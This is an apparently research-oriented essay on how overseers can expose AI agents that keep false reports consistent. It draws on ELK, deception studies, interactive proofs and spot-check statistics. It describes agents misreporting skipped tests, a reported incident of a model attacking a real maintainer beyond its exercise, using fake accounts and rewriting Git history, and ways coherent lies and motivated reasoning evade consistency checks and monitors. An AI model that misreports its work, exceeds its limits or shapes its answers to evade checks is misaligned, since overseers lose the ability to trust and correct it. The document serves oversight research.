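| 5,000 | 50% | 93% | 3% | 69% |

Under the 1/rank assumption, the model would need about 2,800 prepared answers to have an even chance of covering all five. That is far fewer than the 150,000 that Park and colleagues generated, which took about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds each. A large table can still leave gaps because real questions have far more than 10,000 possible forms. Park and colleagues measured coverage of 8% to 22.5%.

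The five draws also have to be independent. If the overseer of the agent that skipped 80 tests asks five versions of the question about total time, one prepared figure may answer all five. A question outside the prepared set may not expose the model either, since it may have time to work out an answer before replying.

The calculation assumes that each prepared answer covers one question, as in an answer table. A model can cover far more questions by deriving its answers from a single false account, since a few written lines can be enough for it to answer questions it never listed.

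## Keeping a false account consistent across many questions

A model that works from a single false account can answer questions that a table of prepared answers would miss. Its answers also stay consistent with each other, which makes its false report harder to expose by questioning alone.

### Two ways to defend a false report

Suppose the agent that skipped 80 tests has stored two answers: it ran 200 tests, and all of them passed. The overseer then asks how long the run took, which the agent's table of stored answers doesn't cover. The true total of 360 seconds would contradict the agent's report, and so would a plausible guess such as eight minutes. The agent could match the report by answering 600 seconds, or three seconds for each of 200 tests, but it would then be working out the answer from its false account instead of looking it up in the table.

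An agent that starts with an account needs only a few facts, in this case 200 tests, 3 seconds each and no failures.

| Question | Answer table with two entries | Single false account | System log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tests ran? | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Did they pass? | All passed | All passed | Results for 120 only |
| How long did the run take? | No entry | 600 seconds | 360 seconds |
| How long did the first half take? | No entry | 300 seconds | 180 seconds |
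| How long did a particular skipped test take? | No entry | 3 seconds | No record of it |

A longer table of prepared answers covers more questions, but its entries also have to agree with each other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Even checking every pair can miss contradictions among three or more answers. For example, any two of the claims "200 tests", "3 seconds per test" and "360 seconds in total" can be true together, but all three cannot. A model avoids this problem if it correctly derives its answers from one account.

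### The limit of consistency checks

Let w stand for what happened and w′ for the false account. The model answers each question q as if w′ had happened:

a(q) = the answer to q that is true in w′

These answers pass any consistency check, because all of them are true in w′, and asking a thousand more questions doesn't change this.

This argument assumes that w′ is possible, that it is detailed enough to settle every question, and that the model derives answers without mistakes. Real models often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, so consistency checks do catch some lies, but they cannot distinguish a true account from a complete and coherent false one.

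An outside record can expose a false account if the record would look different had w′, the version of events in the account, happened. The total time in the log would differ, but a list of the files in the test suite would be the same either way, so checking the account against that list wouldn't show that it was false.

### What coherence costs

Every false claim implies other facts, such as the extra time and money that 80 more tests would have taken, and a coherent account has to include them. Some of these facts would appear in records that the agent may not know about, such as a build server's timestamps or a cloud provider's invoice.

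An agent that knows about one record may still contradict another. Suppose it learns that the overseer can see the total time, 360 seconds. It could claim that each of the 200 tests took 1.8 seconds, which fits that total. But the log also has an entry for each of the 120 tests that ran, and those entries show 3 seconds per test, which contradicts the new claim.

An honest agent has an advantage because the events it describes also produced the records. A true account fits all accurate records, including ones the agent doesn't know about, whereas a false account fits only those the agent planned for and those that would be the same if the account were true. The advantage is smaller in practice because honest agents miscount and records contain errors.

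A lie that changes fewer facts is easier to keep coherent. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) grades agents that face questions about a hidden wrongdoing, and separates fabrication from misdirection. An agent fabricates if it makes a materially false statement about the problem's cause or its own responsibility. It misdirects if it presents innocent explanations as the main cause, even if it also admits the wrongdoing. Misdirection need not contradict any record. For example, if a bug reaches users, an agent that had skipped 80 tests could blame an outdated library that really was outdated. The log would support what the agent said about the library, and the overseer would have to ask about the tests to learn more.

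### The human simulator

Sometimes the overseer has no record that would reveal the falsehood. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this case using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if the AI carries out a planned sequence of actions. If a plan would let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the camera will still show what looks like the diamond. The predictor may have inferred the theft, but a person watching the predicted video would not know about it.

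The researchers propose adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple cases where people know the right answer. Training might produce a direct translator, which translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions and answers with that. The two give the same answers in training as long as people judge the training cases correctly. If people make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

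When the camera fools people, the human simulator's answers form a single consistent false account, because they all come from the picture of events that a person would form. The simulator needs a good model of the overseer, but no list of expected questions. In the software example, it would answer 600 seconds to a developer who had read only the report, and 360 seconds to one who had also read the log. Trick questions with known answers would not expose it, because it is accurate wherever the overseer already knows the truth. A record could expose the simulator if the overseer had read that record and the simulator's answers did not reflect this.

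Christiano and colleagues consider changing the training data so that a human simulator would get some answers wrong. A person could operate the building, try to fool other people and then supply the correct answers. But a simulator could succeed on those cases by checking for every trick a human operator might think of, and still miss tricks that rely on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more, but ordinary training might discover some knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing they would recognize as a diamond, and then they couldn't label the answers.

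Other remedies add a penalty during training for some feature that a human simulator would probably have.

| What training penalizes | Why this might favor the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs an entire model of human beliefs, while a translator needs only a way to convert concepts | As the predictor grows, translation can become more complex than simulating a person |
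| Computation | A simulator has to reason through the human model, while a translator can look up what the predictor already knows | The human reasoning needed in training may be easy, and looking things up in a huge predictor may be slow |
| Use of results that the predictor computes late | A translator can find out about a theft before the predictor finishes the video | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
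| Working with many different predictors | A simulator needs only the predicted video, which many predictors could supply | A simulator could memorize one simple predictor and answer nonsensically with any other |

Training could also penalize inconsistency across different situations. A human simulator might report tampering in one video but not in another with nearly identical actions, because a person would notice it only in the first. If training compared randomly chosen sets of situations, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might take less computation.

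The counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass whatever checks people can apply. The researchers suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth, whereas people also use other principles to choose between consistent stories, such as preferring simple explanations that have worked before. The strategy matters only if it takes little compute. They suspect that this is sometimes the case, since the compute it needs depends mainly on what people can check rather than on how complex the predictor is. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still greatly reduce the compute needed for honesty.

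*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations, then answers as if that world were real. This is a single false account, almost exactly as described above, except that the reporter chooses it at random from those a person would find believable.

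These counterexamples do not show that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every case, so they rejected a remedy once they could describe one possible case in which it failed. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. The more immediate lesson for an overseer is that a model's answers can be consistent simply because it predicts the overseer's beliefs well.

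### Lies told on instruction

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models sustain a lie, using 600 questions divided equally between trivia, translation and mathematics. They told five models to give misleading answers and to keep them consistent. They put the instruction either in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behavior, or in the user's first message. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the same model answered correctly without the instruction.

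After each deceptive answer, the model did an unrelated task and then received one follow-up question. For trivia, the follow-up paraphrased the original question. For translation and mathematics, another model wrote a new problem that built on the false answer, so the tested model had to keep using that answer to stay consistent. If the second answer was also deceptive, the researchers judged whether it was consistent with the first.

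| Model and place of the instruction | Deceptive first answers | Stayed deceptive on the follow-up | Consistent, among those that stayed deceptive | Consistent lies, as a share of deceptive first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, system prompt | 383 of 543 | 91.1% | 75.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, user message | 244 of 583 | 81.1% | 87.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 of 583 | 73.1% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
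| o1-preview, user message | 178 of 571 | 46.6% | 60.2% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, system prompt | 543 of 553 | 8.5% | 52.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, user message | 547 of 553 | 8.0% | 50.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, system prompt | 463 of 580 | 7.3% | 47.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, user message | 544 of 580 | 7.2% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts and comes closest to showing how often a lie survived one follow-up. OpenAI's o1 stayed deceptive most often, but a quarter of its second lies were inconsistent with the first, so only 263 of its 383 original lies survived. GPT-4o did about as well, because it abandoned more lies but kept the rest more consistent. Gemini and Llama lied readily at first and then nearly always stopped. A model's willingness to lie on instruction was evidently a poor predictor of its ability to sustain the lie.

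Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the results were weaker because it is difficult to both remember the instruction to deceive and build on the earlier false answer. The placement of the instruction also affected o1, which refused every time the instruction was in the user's message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or said that it was giving a false answer, so the researchers left it out of the results.

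One follow-up is a mild test. If o1's lies had a 68.7% chance of surviving each of five follow-ups independently, only about 15% would survive all five. The true figure could be higher, since a model with a coherent account might answer all five consistently, or lower, since each new answer must fit all the earlier ones. The study also has no comparable rate for honest answers, so it does not show how often an honest model would seem to contradict itself. All five models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

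The type of follow-up question also matters. A model can pass a paraphrased trivia question by repeating its first answer, so a table of stored answers would be enough. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which describes a dataset for training lie detectors, sorts follow-up questions into thirteen categories. One is direct questions such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?", which a stored "yes" would answer whatever the lie was about. Questions in other categories ask for specifics or commit the model to what its answer implies, so it has to extend the false account. About half of the questions are fixed text, and the rest are written for each conversation. A third of the follow-up answers are templates, so the dataset cannot measure how well models sustain lies on their own.

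### Falsehoods that nobody requested

A model that lies on instruction shows that it can maintain a falsehood, but not that it would do so unprompted. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) therefore separates prompts that give a model a reason to lie from ordinary prompts that do not. It asks each question in direct and logically reversed forms, so that a model's preference for certain answers does not look like deception. It also uses inconsistency to distinguish deception from error, on the grounds that a mistaken model gives consistently wrong answers. By that standard, a model with a complete and coherent false account would look mistaken rather than deceptive.

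Some unrequested falsehoods are hard to call lies. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), simulated users described personal experiences and invited the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model invented a life story of its own, such as a working-class childhood or a recent breakup, on about 40% of turns. It still did so on 22% of turns with a plain assistant prompt, so a role-playing instruction does not fully explain the behavior. The experiment measured how often the stories appeared and did not test whether the model could keep them consistent under questioning.

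Pressure to achieve a goal produces cases closer to the agent that skipped 80 tests. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents post workplace messages in the name of employees who want particular tasks. One agent, posting as Carol, wrote that she was not taking a task. Two minutes later, again as Carol, it wrote that somebody else had refused the task. The first message exposed the falsehood without any outside record. Adding a sentence that asked for honesty did not resolve the conflict between telling the truth and getting what the employee wanted.

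Long interactions may give models more reasons to lie. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested models on extended tasks under a simulated supervisor and found more deception in models that needed more rounds to finish. But those models may have lied more because they were struggling to meet the supervisor's requirements, rather than because the interactions were longer. The comparison also doesn't show whether their lies stayed consistent.

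The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. TechSpot reports that one invented person insisted the code was safe and another backed up the claim. AISI said this was the first deception "of this severity" that it had seen a model direct at a real person unprompted. AISI (2026) found that the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

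When challenged, the model also rewrote Git history, the record of changes to code, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Changing a record can be easier than inventing an account that fits it, so an overseer who wants to rely on a log has to keep it where the agent has no permission to write.

### When the answers are true and the conduct is not

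After the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared what models did with what they said about it. When an agent's context fills up, it continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then gave a model the edited summary and either let it continue the task with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

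After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct.

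Under questioning, the models often gave true answers that contradicted what the same models did when they continued the task. They were not sustaining a false account. An overseer who relied on the answers would have learned that a model could recognize the harm, but might have wrongly concluded that it would refrain from causing it. Only a record of the model's actions could correct that conclusion. The experiment used hacking exercises, and the models sometimes suspected they were in a simulation, so the rates may not apply to other work.

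Järviniemi and colleagues also found a pattern of poor reasoning that always favored continuing the attack. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached that conclusion more often as the task went on, without better evidence for it.

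They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Motivated reasoning could produce a consistent false account even if the model never planned what to tell an overseer, because the model would rely on the same account when it acted and when it answered. It can also mislead anyone who monitors the model's reasoning. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

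### Prepared or improvised

A consistent false answer is evidence of preparation only if the model worked it out, at least partly, before the question arrived. Vaugrante and colleagues did not test for this. Each model's first false answer remained in the conversation, so the model could reread it after seeing the follow-up and improvise a consistent answer. The unrelated task before the follow-up gave the model time to prepare, but the researchers judged only its answers.

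Reasoning written before a statement can provide better evidence. In *Trilemma*'s examples, an agent considers claiming that an employee is well suited to a task. It first notes that this would be a contradiction, then later concludes that the wording is truthful or at least defensible. The agent is preparing in a small way, by checking a claim for consistency before anyone has questioned it. But the reasoning doesn't show that the agent expected a follow-up question or worked out an answer to one.

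Researchers also need a way to tell whether the model recognized the falsehood. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets strict criteria for deception that arises from instructions or pressure. The reasoning must give clear evidence that the model recognized the falsehood and went on to present it as credible, and the final output must carry out or substantially assist the deception. There must also be an identifiable recipient and a specific false impression. An ordinary mistake does not qualify, and neither would a false account that the reasoning treats as true throughout, even if the account stayed consistent under questioning.

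The model's invented life stories appeared in 39% of its reasoning texts and 36% of its replies, so the model was not stating the truth in its reasoning and hiding it in its replies. A model that improvises a falsehood in its reasoning and repeats it in its reply can look as consistent as one that planned a lie.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what it has computed, including any answers it has prepared. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model. Anthropic's tools for examining Mythos Preview's internal state indicated that, in about 29% of transcripts, it suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

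## Random questions against answers fixed in advance

A model that answers from a table or a finished account can't adjust its answers after seeing the questions, as an improvising model can. An overseer can exploit this by drawing questions at random once the answers are fixed. Theoretical computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s, as part of their work on how a weak verifier could check the claims of a much more powerful prover.

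### Coloring four points with three colors

Six lines join four points, one line for each pair. Two copies of a model output the claim that they can color the points with three colors so that no line has the same color at both ends. The claim is false because at least two of the four points must share a color, and a line joins them.

To test the claim, the verifier separates the copies so they can't communicate, then asks each for the color of one point. In half the rounds, both copies receive the same point and must name the same color. In the other half, they receive the two ends of a line and must name different colors. The verifier chooses the kind of round, the point and the line at random, and neither copy learns which point the other received.

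Before the separation, the copies can agree on any plan. Every plan amounts to two lists, one for each copy, that give a color for each point. If the lists are identical, at least one line has the same color at both ends, and the verifier picks that line with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. If the lists differ at some point, the verifier asks both copies about it with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The best plan is therefore a shared list with a single bad line, which each round exposes with probability 1/12. Choosing among several plans at random doesn't help, because the average plan can't do better than the best one.

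The chance that the false claim goes undetected for n rounds is at most (11/12)ⁿ, however long the copies spent preparing. For 35 rounds, this upper bound is 4.8%.

A single copy that receives both questions before answering passes every round. If the questions name the same point, it gives the same color both times. If they name two points, it gives two different colors, so it never needs a coloring of all four points.

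With four points, the verifier could ask for the whole coloring and look for the bad line. Random questions become useful when the whole coloring is too long to read. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* describes the same test for any number of colors and any graph, meaning any set of points with lines joining some of them. If every point and line is equally likely to be chosen, each round exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/(points + lines), which is 1/10 for the four points. For a graph with 1,000 points and 10,000 lines, the probability may be only 1/11,000, and the verifier would then need about 33,000 rounds for a 95% chance of exposing the false claim.

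The rounds also have to take place one after another. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, describe a different game that two provers can win at most half the time. If two rounds were independent, the provers could win both with probability at most 1/4. But when the verifier sends the questions for both rounds together, the provers can coordinate their answers across the rounds and win both with probability 3/8.

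Experimenters have enforced the separation with distance. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) reports three-coloring tests in which each prover had to answer before a signal traveling at the speed of light could arrive from the other. The provers had a real coloring, and the test let them show this without revealing it. Honest provers also have to prepare. In *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025), the provers started in the same place and stored shared random numbers for every round, including a random renaming of the colors, so that their answers would match after they moved apart.

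Keeping the provers far apart does not protect the verifier if the provers share entangled quantum particles. *Quantum Coloring Games on Complete Graphs* (2026) mentions a graph that needs five colors, but entangled players can answer as if four were enough. Copies of a language model on ordinary computers cannot do this because they share no entangled particles.

### What a verifier can check by asking

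In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time asks random questions of a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim almost every time, and any prover must have only a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

The coloring test doesn't work on a single prover, because that prover can adapt. Algebra provides another way to test one. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, describe a protocol for checking a sum with too many terms to add up. In a miniature version, the prover claims that the values of x + y total 5 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 4.

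1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3 for the two values of x, or 4 in total. To support its claim of 5, the prover has to send a different straight line, such as 3x + 1.
2. The verifier draws a random value of x from 0 to 100. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. At x = 37, the prover now has to defend 112, though the true value is 75.
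3. The verifier fixes x at 37 and asks for the remaining formula in y. The true formula is 37 + y, which gives 75 in total, so the prover has to send another false line to reach 112.
4. The verifier draws a random value of y, works out 37 + y itself and compares.

The prover avoids detection only if one of its false lines meets the true line at the value the verifier draws. The verifier catches it with probability at least 98%. The prover can adapt its answers, but each false answer commits it to another false answer about a simpler sum, and the verifier can check the last one without the prover's help. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ additions.

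Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed this method, and Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which one prover can convince a fast verifier. A verifier is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if its running time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. A typical example is working out who can force a win in a two-player game of limited length.

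Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers, who may agree on a strategy but cannot communicate once the questions begin. Fortnow and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects in a bank robbery. Innocent suspects can make a better case to the police from separate rooms, where each can confirm the other's story without having heard it.

Babai and colleagues proved that MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems for which several separated provers can prove a "yes" answer to a fast verifier. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, such as whether three colors are enough to color an exponentially large graph described by a short program. Most theoretical computer scientists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

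### Provers and tables

Fortnow and colleagues explain much of this additional power by proving that several separated provers are equivalent to a fixed oracle, a table of answers to every possible question, completed before the verifier asks any.

A table of fixed answers can easily replace the provers. Each prover's reply depends only on the messages it has received, so the table can list in advance its reply to every possible series of messages. Replacing a table with provers is harder, because the provers must be kept from adapting their answers to the questions they have already heard. In Babai and colleagues' version of the proof, the verifier asks the first prover every question it would have looked up in the table, then puts one of them, chosen at random, to the second prover. The second prover has heard only that question, so it cannot fit its answer to the others.

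Suppose the verifier asks the first prover 20 questions, and the first prover changes one answer to fit the others. The verifier then asks the second prover one of those 20 questions, chosen at random, so the second prover's answer exposes the change with probability at least 1/20. Running the procedure 59 times raises this to at least 95%.

These theorems allow the provers unlimited preparation time and computing power. The guarantee holds even against a liar who has memorized a table of answers to every question, because the proof already assumes such a table. An oracle differs from a single prover only in that its answers can't depend on earlier questions. Babai and colleagues call this a "seemingly slight difference" and credit it with the apparent jump from PSPACE to NEXP.

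| Who or what answers | Class that a fast verifier can check | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| One prover that can adapt | PSPACE | Who can force a win in a game of limited length |
| Two or more separated provers | NEXP | Whether three colors are enough for an exponentially large graph |
| A fixed table of answers | NEXP | The same |
| A fixed table from which the verifier reads only a few bits | NP | Whether three colors are enough for an ordinary graph |

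The last row describes the PCP theorem, which concerns probabilistically checkable proofs. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to the theorem, a prover can rewrite a solution to any NP problem so that a verifier learns something useful about its correctness from a few randomly chosen bits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the number of bits as three. Reading more bits reduces the chance of error.

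### Spreading an error across the whole proof

*Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (Setty, Blumberg and Walfish, 2011) contrasts ordinary audits with probabilistically checkable proofs. If a computer alters one important bit, an ordinary audit will probably miss the change unless it checks nearly everything. A probabilistically checkable proof works like an error-correcting code, which spreads the information in each bit over the whole text. A single wrong step then makes the proof fail in many places, and a few random readings are likely to find one of them.

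Zhang and colleagues use an older check by Freivalds that shows the same effect on a small scale. A model multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B, and reports a result C with 400 entries. If one entry is wrong, a reviewer who recalculates one random entry finds the error with probability 1/400. The reviewer can instead draw a random column t of zeros and ones, calculate B × t and then A × (B × t), and compare the result with C × t. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2. Five such checks miss an error with probability at most 1/32 and take 11,700 additions and multiplications in total, while multiplying the matrices directly takes 15,600.

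A long proof is impractical to send to the verifier, but if the prover keeps it, the prover might change it while answering. Setty and colleagues therefore have the prover commit to the proof cryptographically before answering questions about it, and every later answer has to agree with the commitment. One run of their checks could miss an error with a probability of nearly 7/8, so they planned for about 80 runs, which brought the probability that all of them miss it below 3 in 100,000.

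Their prototype checked matrix multiplication. The prover did about 12m times the work of multiplying two m × m matrices, and the verifier saved effort only when m was above 600. Earlier designs had required too much computation by more than 11 orders of magnitude. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, recall a promise from 1991 that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, report that compact proofs from this line of research are now widely used.

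These systems all check a computation that someone can write out exactly. An agent's report on its own work rarely comes in that form, so the overseer usually has to rely on ordinary spot checks.

### Spot checks on 200 tests

To check the agent that skipped 80 of its 200 tests, the overseer can pick a test at random, ask the agent for the result and look for the matching entry in the system log. Even if the agent has prepared a convincing result for every skipped test, this won't help it, because the log has no entries for those tests.

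If the overseer picks six different tests, the chance that all six are among the 120 that ran is

(120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116 × 115) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 × 195) ≈ 4.4%

Six requests therefore expose the false report about 95% of the time. Smaller gaps are much harder to find. If the agent had skipped only two tests, k different requests would miss both with probability (200 − k)(199 − k) / (200 × 199), so the overseer would need 155 requests to bring this below 5%. If it allowed repeats, it would need 299 requests, more than the number of tests.

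Honest agents also fail some checks, for example when the log loses an entry or the agent misreads a test's name. The last column below assumes that an honest agent has an independent 1% chance of failing each check and that the overseer rejects the report after a single failure.

| Tests missing | Different requests needed to catch the lie 95% of the time | Chance that an honest agent passes them all |
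|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 94% |
| 40 | 13 | 88% |
| 20 | 27 | 76% |
| 10 | 51 | 60% |
| 2 | 155 | 21% |
| 1 | 190 | 15% |

With 155 requests, the overseer would wrongly reject about four out of five honest reports.

Tolerating one failure helps when many tests are missing. If the overseer makes ten requests and rejects only after two failures, it still catches the agent that skipped 80 tests about 96% of the time, and an honest agent passes 99.6% of the time. The same approach can't detect two missing tests. A sample of 155 contains 1.55 of them on average, and honest mistakes produce the same average number of failures. The overseer can't distinguish these cases by counting failures, so it has to find out what caused each failure.

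Checking a total can reveal a skipped test with fewer requests than checking tests individually. If 200 tests each take exactly 3 seconds, skipping one lowers the total in the log from 600 seconds to 597. This is a crude version of how a probabilistically checkable proof spreads an error so that a few checks can find it. But real tests vary in length, and a variation of a few seconds would hide one missing test, though not 80.

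### Evidence that accumulates

So far, the overseer has decided in advance how many checks to run. In practice, people often keep asking until they feel satisfied, but stopping whenever the answers look good makes a false claim more likely to get through. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a running score.

The score M starts at 1. Before each check, the overseer needs a number q, the highest probability with which a false claim could pass that check, whatever the model answers. A pass multiplies the score by 1/q, and a failure ends the review with a rejection. The overseer accepts the claim only when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that it is willing to take:

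after n passes, M = 1 / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), and the overseer accepts once M ≥ 1/δ

For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q with probability at most q and otherwise sets it to zero, so the score doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20.

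This limit holds for the whole review, even if the overseer stops after any check and the model adapts each answer to everything that came before, as long as the overseer accepts only at the threshold. It also holds when the overseer makes mistakes, with an adjustment. If a person is known to carry out a check correctly with probability at least c, then 1 − c(1 − q) replaces q, so each pass counts for less.

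For a gap of 80 or more tests, q is at most 0.6. Six passes raise the score to (5/3)⁶ ≈ 21.4, which matches the earlier calculation. If the overseer wants protection against even one missing test, q is 199/200, and the score takes 598 passes to reach 20 when the overseer may draw the same test twice. If it never repeats a test, the score after k passes is 200/(200 − k), which reaches 20 at k = 190.

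False alarms set an upper limit on the length of a review. Each additional check makes the overseer less likely to accept a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for lengths that keep both errors acceptably rare. If honest agents fail 1% of checks and the overseer wants to accept at least 90% of honest reports, the overseer can run at most ten checks. Reviews of six to ten checks work for a gap of 80 tests. For a gap of two tests, no length works, and the overseer would have to improve the checks instead of adding more.

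Suppose the conference schedule in the researchers' example has 100 requirements and the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly. The schedule must then pass 332 checks to bring the risk down to 5%. An organizer with time for only 20 checks could never reach that threshold and would have to reject every schedule, good or bad. Going through all 100 requirements once would be better, if the organizer could do so reliably.

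### Follow-up questions

Purely random questioning wastes information, because the overseer should be able to follow up on an answer that looks odd. But following up lets the model's answers influence what the overseer asks next, so a model that lies skillfully could steer the overseer toward questions with safe answers.

Zhang and colleagues keep the guarantee by reserving part of the questioning for random draws. Before each round, the overseer fixes a probability λ of asking a random question from the complete list. The rest of the time, it may follow the conversation. If a random question exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then

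q = 1 − λρ

even if the follow-up questions never catch anything. With 80 missing tests, ρ is 0.4. An overseer that asks a random question half the time has q = 0.8 and needs 14 passes instead of six. In the scheduling example, reducing the random share to one fifth raises the requirement from 332 passes to 1,663.

The formula leaves out any benefit from follow-up questions because nobody knows how often they work. They may still catch a lie early, since a failed check on any kind of question leads to rejection.

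Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without random draws or a threshold. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to the 198 very difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that a smaller model was judging it and to keep its defense convincing, Haiku accepted 18, but the difference could be due to chance.

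The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an even harder test, though Sonnet had no instructions to deceive this time. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a revision, and only 25.0% of its right ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the same roles, with 36.9% of wrong answers and 73.5% of right ones accepted. Free questioning evidently depends on how well the questioner understands the subject, and a known value of q would remove that dependence. No people took part in these simulations, so they don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

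### What the guarantees depend on

The draw has to be unpredictable. If the agent could foresee which six tests the overseer would ask for, it could run those six, skip the other 194 and pass every check. The overseer also has to draw from a complete list that the agent didn't influence, because an agent that supplied the list could leave out the entries it wanted to hide. In the scheduling example, the organizer writes out all the requirements before the conversation starts.

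Checks that compare two copies work only if neither copy can learn the other's question, and a shared notes file or tool could be enough to pass it on. The theorems allow provers to agree on everything before questioning, which two copies of one model with the same context have in effect already done. Comparing one agent's answers with a log doesn't require a second copy.

Finally, the overseer needs something it can check independently. In the coloring game, this is the rule that the two ends of a line must differ, and the fact that no coloring satisfies it everywhere. Any list the copies prepare must therefore contain a contradiction, and random questions will eventually expose it. The false report of 200 tests need not contain one, so two separated copies that answer from the same account would agree in every round. There is no equivalent of the coloring game's 1/12 here, so the overseer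 needs the log.

### When the check is a human judgment

Nobody can write down a formula for whether a contract is fair or a piece of code is easy to maintain, so the verifier can only ask a person and accept the verdict. Theorists therefore treat human judgment as a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false when the computation can query such a box.

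The miniature sum shows why the algebraic method breaks down. Its last step required the value of x + y at x = 37, although the original problem used only 0 and 1. Suppose the formula instead contained a reviewer's verdict on one of two paragraphs, labeled 0 and 1. The verifier would then need a verdict on paragraph 37, which does not exist. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow argues that this kind of algebra is why the theorems do not carry over, and shows that IP = PSPACE still holds for certain black boxes with enough algebraic structure.

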